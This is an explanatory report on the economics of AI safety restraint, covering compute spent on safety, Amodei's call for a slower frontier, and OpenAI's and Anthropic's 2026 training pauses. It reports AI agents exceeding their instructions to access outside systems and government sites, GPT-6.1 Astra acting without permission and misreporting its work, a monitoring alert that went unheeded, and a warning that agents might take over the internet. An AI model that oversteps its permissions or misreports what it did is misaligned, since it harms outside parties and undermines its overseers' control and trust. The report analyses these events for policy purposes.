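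Publishing research would also change the incentive. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, since none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Real open models share much less than this. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which gives rivals something to copy, but developers still keep much of their research private and gain from being first, so they still have a reason to race.

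In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord may reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is limited evidence on whether voluntary measures work over the long term.

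### How much computing power goes to safety

How a company divides its computing power would be better evidence of its priorities than its promises are. About two thirds of Anthropic's computing costs go to research, training and internal use, but that figure combines safety research with capability work, so the safety share could be large or very small. The two are also hard to separate, because some safety work makes a model easier to sell.

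In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the company never provided that share, citing people familiar with the team.

An AI developer that devotes more computing to safety has to take it from other uses, such as serving customers or capability research. Five per cent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 was about $450 million. Each dollar it spent serving customers brought in $6.80 on average, so moving that amount away from serving customers could have cost it about $3 billion in sales, nearly a fifth of its revenue. Taking the same amount from capability research would have cost no immediate sales. A company under pressure to meet its revenue targets would therefore take it from research, unless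 it expected the resulting delay to cost even more.

Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares taking computing for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Only the second slows capability research, which gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives. In his baseline case, safety work using computing taken from customers, with most of it done early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point, given his limits on how much service customers can lose and how long new abilities can be delayed.

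A safety quota helps less than a common limit on speed. In his race model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing on safety lowers the probability from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4.1% under the common limit. He assumes that laboratories start with 5% on safety, a figure not measured at any company. The results therefore compare policies within his model and are only weak evidence of what a given share would achieve at Anthropic.

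### Amodei's call for a slower frontier

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was now helping to build its successors. He warned that a group of agents somewhat more capable than those that had attacked outside computers during an OpenAI test in July might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

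He proposed three steps, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier laboratory with access similar to an employee's. Laboratories in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, under an antitrust exemption. Governments would then try to reach agreements with China, beginning with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and possibly ending in a full pause. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days.

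The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Amodei said limits on speed would depend on joint agreement. The theory predicts this division. A company loses little ground in the race by letting evaluators in, so it can do this before its rivals do. It would lose much more by slowing down, and most of the benefit would go to others.

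Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that firms may support regulation because common rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Another explanation is that established companies want rules that keep competitors out, as the economist George Stigler argued about regulation in general. Stigler's explanation would fit rules that mainly burden small developers, while Bueno de Mesquita's would better fit a limit on the leaders' own training, although that limit could also save the leaders a lot of money.

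Verification is a serious problem for any such limit. Amodei compares the limit with the arms control treaties of the 1970s, but The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the laboratories could see the difference, so the second step depends on the first, and any country that refuses to admit evaluators would remain outside the agreement.

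Critics also object that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and to widen its lead over China at the same time. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that America cannot stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips does not end it. On that reasoning, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with China could do more to end such a sprint than the export controls Amodei favours.

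On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a broader promise. Hindustan Times quoted him as saying that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

Read literally, Amodei's statement is closer to Anthropic's 2023 policy than to the one it adopted in 2026, because it contains no exception for competitors. But Amodei did not say what evidence would give the company enough confidence, and under the July policy he and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally make that judgement themselves. Anthropic has already accepted one short delay, to protect a new model against theft, but a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it would be much harder to accept.

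Amodei also said that the listing had put Anthropic in a stronger financial position, which would strengthen its resolve. The company received about $79.4 billion from the sale, enough to pay for roughly nine months of its five largest computing deals at full cost. With that much money, Anthropic could survive a long pause that would have ruined it in 2023, but it also has far more customers to lose to a competitor that does not pause.

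## OpenAI's 2026 training pauses and the model it did not release

OpenAI paused the training of its best models twice between July and October 2026, and in late September it dropped a model it had planned to release within weeks. The pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents went beyond their instructions and accessed outside computer systems or the internet without permission. OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion by late September, so high revenue did not make restraint too costly in this case.

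### What stopped and what restarted

Much of the affected work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. OpenAI explained the July and August pauses in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra* (all 2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the October restart date, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

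| What OpenAI held back | How long | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, starting in July | To secure the training environments and monitor more of the work | Smaller runs continued under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To test the safeguards and gather evidence that models behaved as intended | Restarted |
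| Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | Several weeks from 7 August | Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability | Went on sale in September, with limits on its hacking abilities |
| Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | To add safeguards after an incident on 20 September | Restarted without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced on 28 September | It exceeded its permissions and misreported its work | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

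Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the first pause. OpenAI also kept investing in capacity. While slowing its training, it joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, more than four times the capacity it had at the end of 2025.

OpenAI counts the September pause as 11 days, starting on 20 September, when it stopped the training run involved in the incident. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company decided to halt training of its latest models on 25 September, so the wider stop may have lasted only six days.

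The safeguards OpenAI had added in August worked only partly in the September incident. The company had told staff to pause an activity after a top-priority alert unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reported, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

OpenAI then used teams of AI agents to test its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore seems to have made later training safer, but it is hard to judge from outside how much safer. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, but they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

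### GPT-6.1 Astra

The model OpenAI withheld was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. But it sometimes acted without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done.

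Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off behind these faults. Developers want a model to stay within its limits but not to give up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" in this sense, but she said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on permissions and honest reporting (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

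OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new models. It still had other new models to sell, having introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

OpenAI had given up one release, but seven weeks later it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели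 GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

### What restraint cost OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, and by November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, after the quarter ended, so withholding it could not have reduced third-quarter sales. The revenue growth therefore doesn't show that the pauses cost OpenAI nothing.

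A training pause takes even longer to affect revenue, because customers pay for models that a company has already trained. The large run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra. If those versions arrive late, OpenAI will lose sales then.

OpenAI's July price cut, which probably increased use, and its launch of GPT-6 Astra in early September could also have hidden a loss during the quarter. A run rate of $50 billion implies revenue of about $4.1 billion in September, which leaves an average of about $3 billion a month for July and August. If Astra caused the whole increase, each week that safety work delayed its launch cost OpenAI more than $250 million. The true figure is surely lower, since cheaper models and the end of the summer holidays must have contributed. But the fast growth after Astra's launch supports the claim that delay is expensive at least as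 well as the claim that it costs nothing.

OpenAI also released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, soon after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers who wanted something new could try Sol instead of leaving. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 80% less per output token than GPT-6 Astra, based on the prices of Sol's successor, which were unchanged according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Customers who moved the same work to Sol therefore brought in much less revenue.

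A hypothetical estimate suggests how large the loss from withholding GPT-6.1 Astra might be. Suppose the model would have gone on sale in mid-October and raised OpenAI's total sales by 5% until GPT-6.2 Astra appeared five weeks later:

lost sales = $50 billion × 0.05 × (5 ÷ 52) ≈ $240 million

That is about 2% of a quarter's revenue, far too little to notice in a company growing by half every three months. The loss would be larger if customers left and didn't come back. In October, Moonshot's newest model overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion. Some of that spending might have gone to OpenAI if it had offered a newer model. Fourth-quarter revenue will be the first to reflect such losses, but it will also include sales of GPT-6.2 Astra.

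The cost of unused computing power was probably modest. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 went to research, as in 2025, and every research machine had stood idle for all 25 days of the two pauses, OpenAI would have wasted about $1.7 billion. But much of its research continued, and it could use spare machines to serve customers. By 11 September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its systems (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

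Monitoring may end up displacing more work than the pauses did, because it uses computing power for as long as a developer trains dangerous models, whereas a pause is a one-time loss. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that reduces the monitored work by about 17%, as much as stopping it for 61 days every year. The estimate covers only monitored work, and OpenAI said the computing power needed varied a lot from task to task.

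OpenAI also gave up some sales directly. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. But OpenAI at first offered Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to only a handful of partners, and it warned other customers that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

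OpenAI's valuation rose between March and November, but it fell from about 35 times the company's run rate to about 25 times, so the higher valuation doesn't show that investors ignored the pauses. They may have worried about slower progress, but OpenAI's heavy losses and the October correction to its reported run rate are at least as likely to explain the lower multiple.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said in a statement around the start of December that stopping training had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the harm, because it was asking for common standards that would bind its rivals too.

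None of these sums was large enough to force OpenAI to continue. Its operating loss in the third quarter alone was $10.9 billion, and investors were still willing to fund it. High revenue makes each week of delay more expensive, but it also makes a short delay easier to afford. It therefore does not make pauses of a few weeks too costly. It could still do so for a delay long enough to let a rival take a large share of OpenAI's customers, but OpenAI has not yet had to accept a delay that long.

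### OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing and now plans to list in 2027, a delay that may cost it more than any of its other acts of restraint. The company filed confidential papers in June 2026, but in September Altman cited safety concerns and said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", Business Today reported.

Altman's reason for waiting is plausible, because a private company can pause training without the immediate fall in share price that a listed company would risk. But a public prospectus would also have invited close comparison with Anthropic, whose operating losses were far smaller, so he might have preferred to wait even if none of the incidents had happened.

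While OpenAI waits to list, it has less to spend on computing power. Anthropic's listing raised about $81 billion, while OpenAI's private round might reach $20 billion. An OpenAI listing would reportedly also release $35 billion from Amazon. OpenAI can still raise this money in 2027.

Anthropic announced a delay of its own 11 days after going public, which counts somewhat against Altman's reasoning. However, the company's founders hold a majority of the votes, so they have less to fear from impatient shareholders than most chief executives do.

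### Anthropic's delay and who decided to stop

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic used the time to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It was an awkward time to tell investors about a delay, because Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before.

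Amodei said this delay, unlike OpenAI's pauses, was not a response to an incident. But in the same essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

If a month's delay costs Anthropic at most about $800 million in sales, as estimated earlier, a six-week delay would cost at most about $1.2 billion. The loss could be smaller, because safety work may speed up later stages of training and the company could also make up some of the lost time.

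Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributed the difference to investors' demand for fast releases, which is a reasonable guess, but Amodei is not reported to have said so. Anthropic has been releasing a new version of Opus about every two months, so with a 90-day wait, each model would be out of date before researchers could use it to build its successor.

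Even so, the wait sets research back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes them work 10% faster, they lose about a day and a half of progress in a 14-day wait and nine days in a 90-day wait. The loss grows with the size of the improvement, so it is largest when the new model is much better at AI research than the old one, which is also when caution matters most.

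OpenAI and Anthropic chose to make these stops. A White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans for Astra. But the choice was not entirely free. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards, and the incidents had also brought pressure from lawmakers.

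A company that stops training under a government order reveals little about how much revenue it would give up for safety, because it has no lawful alternative. A voluntary stop is better evidence, although the company may be trying to avoid stricter rules later. Anthropic's earlier suspension of higher-risk training exercises was voluntary, like OpenAI's pauses, and both companies acted after their models had gained access to systems they should not have reached.

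### Do customers reward safety?

Developers would lose less revenue by showing restraint if customers paid for it. Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can control fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that acts without permission could delete a customer's files or pay the wrong supplier, and if it then misreports what it did, the customer may not find out for weeks. OpenAI may therefore have protected its future sales by withholding the model.

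But customers also want an agent that keeps going when work gets difficult, and they don't bear all the harm it causes. Suppose a company gives an agent tasks worth $100 each. A cautious model finishes 50% of them and a more persistent one finishes 60%, so persistence is worth $10 per task. Once in every 500 tasks, the persistent model does something unauthorised that causes $6,000 of damage, an average of $12 per task.

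A customer that bears all the damage should choose the cautious model. If two thirds of the damage falls on other people, the customer loses only $4 per task and comes out $6 ahead with the persistent model, even though that model does more harm than good overall. A developer that considers only what its customers want would then sell the more dangerous model.

The publicly known incidents of 2026 mostly resembled the second case. They affected outsiders such as Hugging Face and US government agencies. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

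There is little sign in the sales figures that customers punished OpenAI for this. The company disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, early in a quarter in which its revenue grew by nearly half, and by September it could not meet demand for Astra. Some customers may have left anyway, since a new model and lower prices could have hidden their departure. Businesses also usually need weeks of engineering to replace a model in a working product, so some that decided to leave in August might not have finished switching until the autumn.

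Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, thinks the commercial damage could still come. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, he said the immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for AI companies' ability to scale. It would take sales records to show whether their growth has begun to suffer.

Comparing customers' spending on OpenAI's models before and after 21 July would help test whether buyers care about safety. If they do, hospitals and banks should have moved more of their work elsewhere than companies with less to lose. But even customers willing to pay more for a safer supplier would have struggled to find one among the largest American developers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, and Google followed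 in September.
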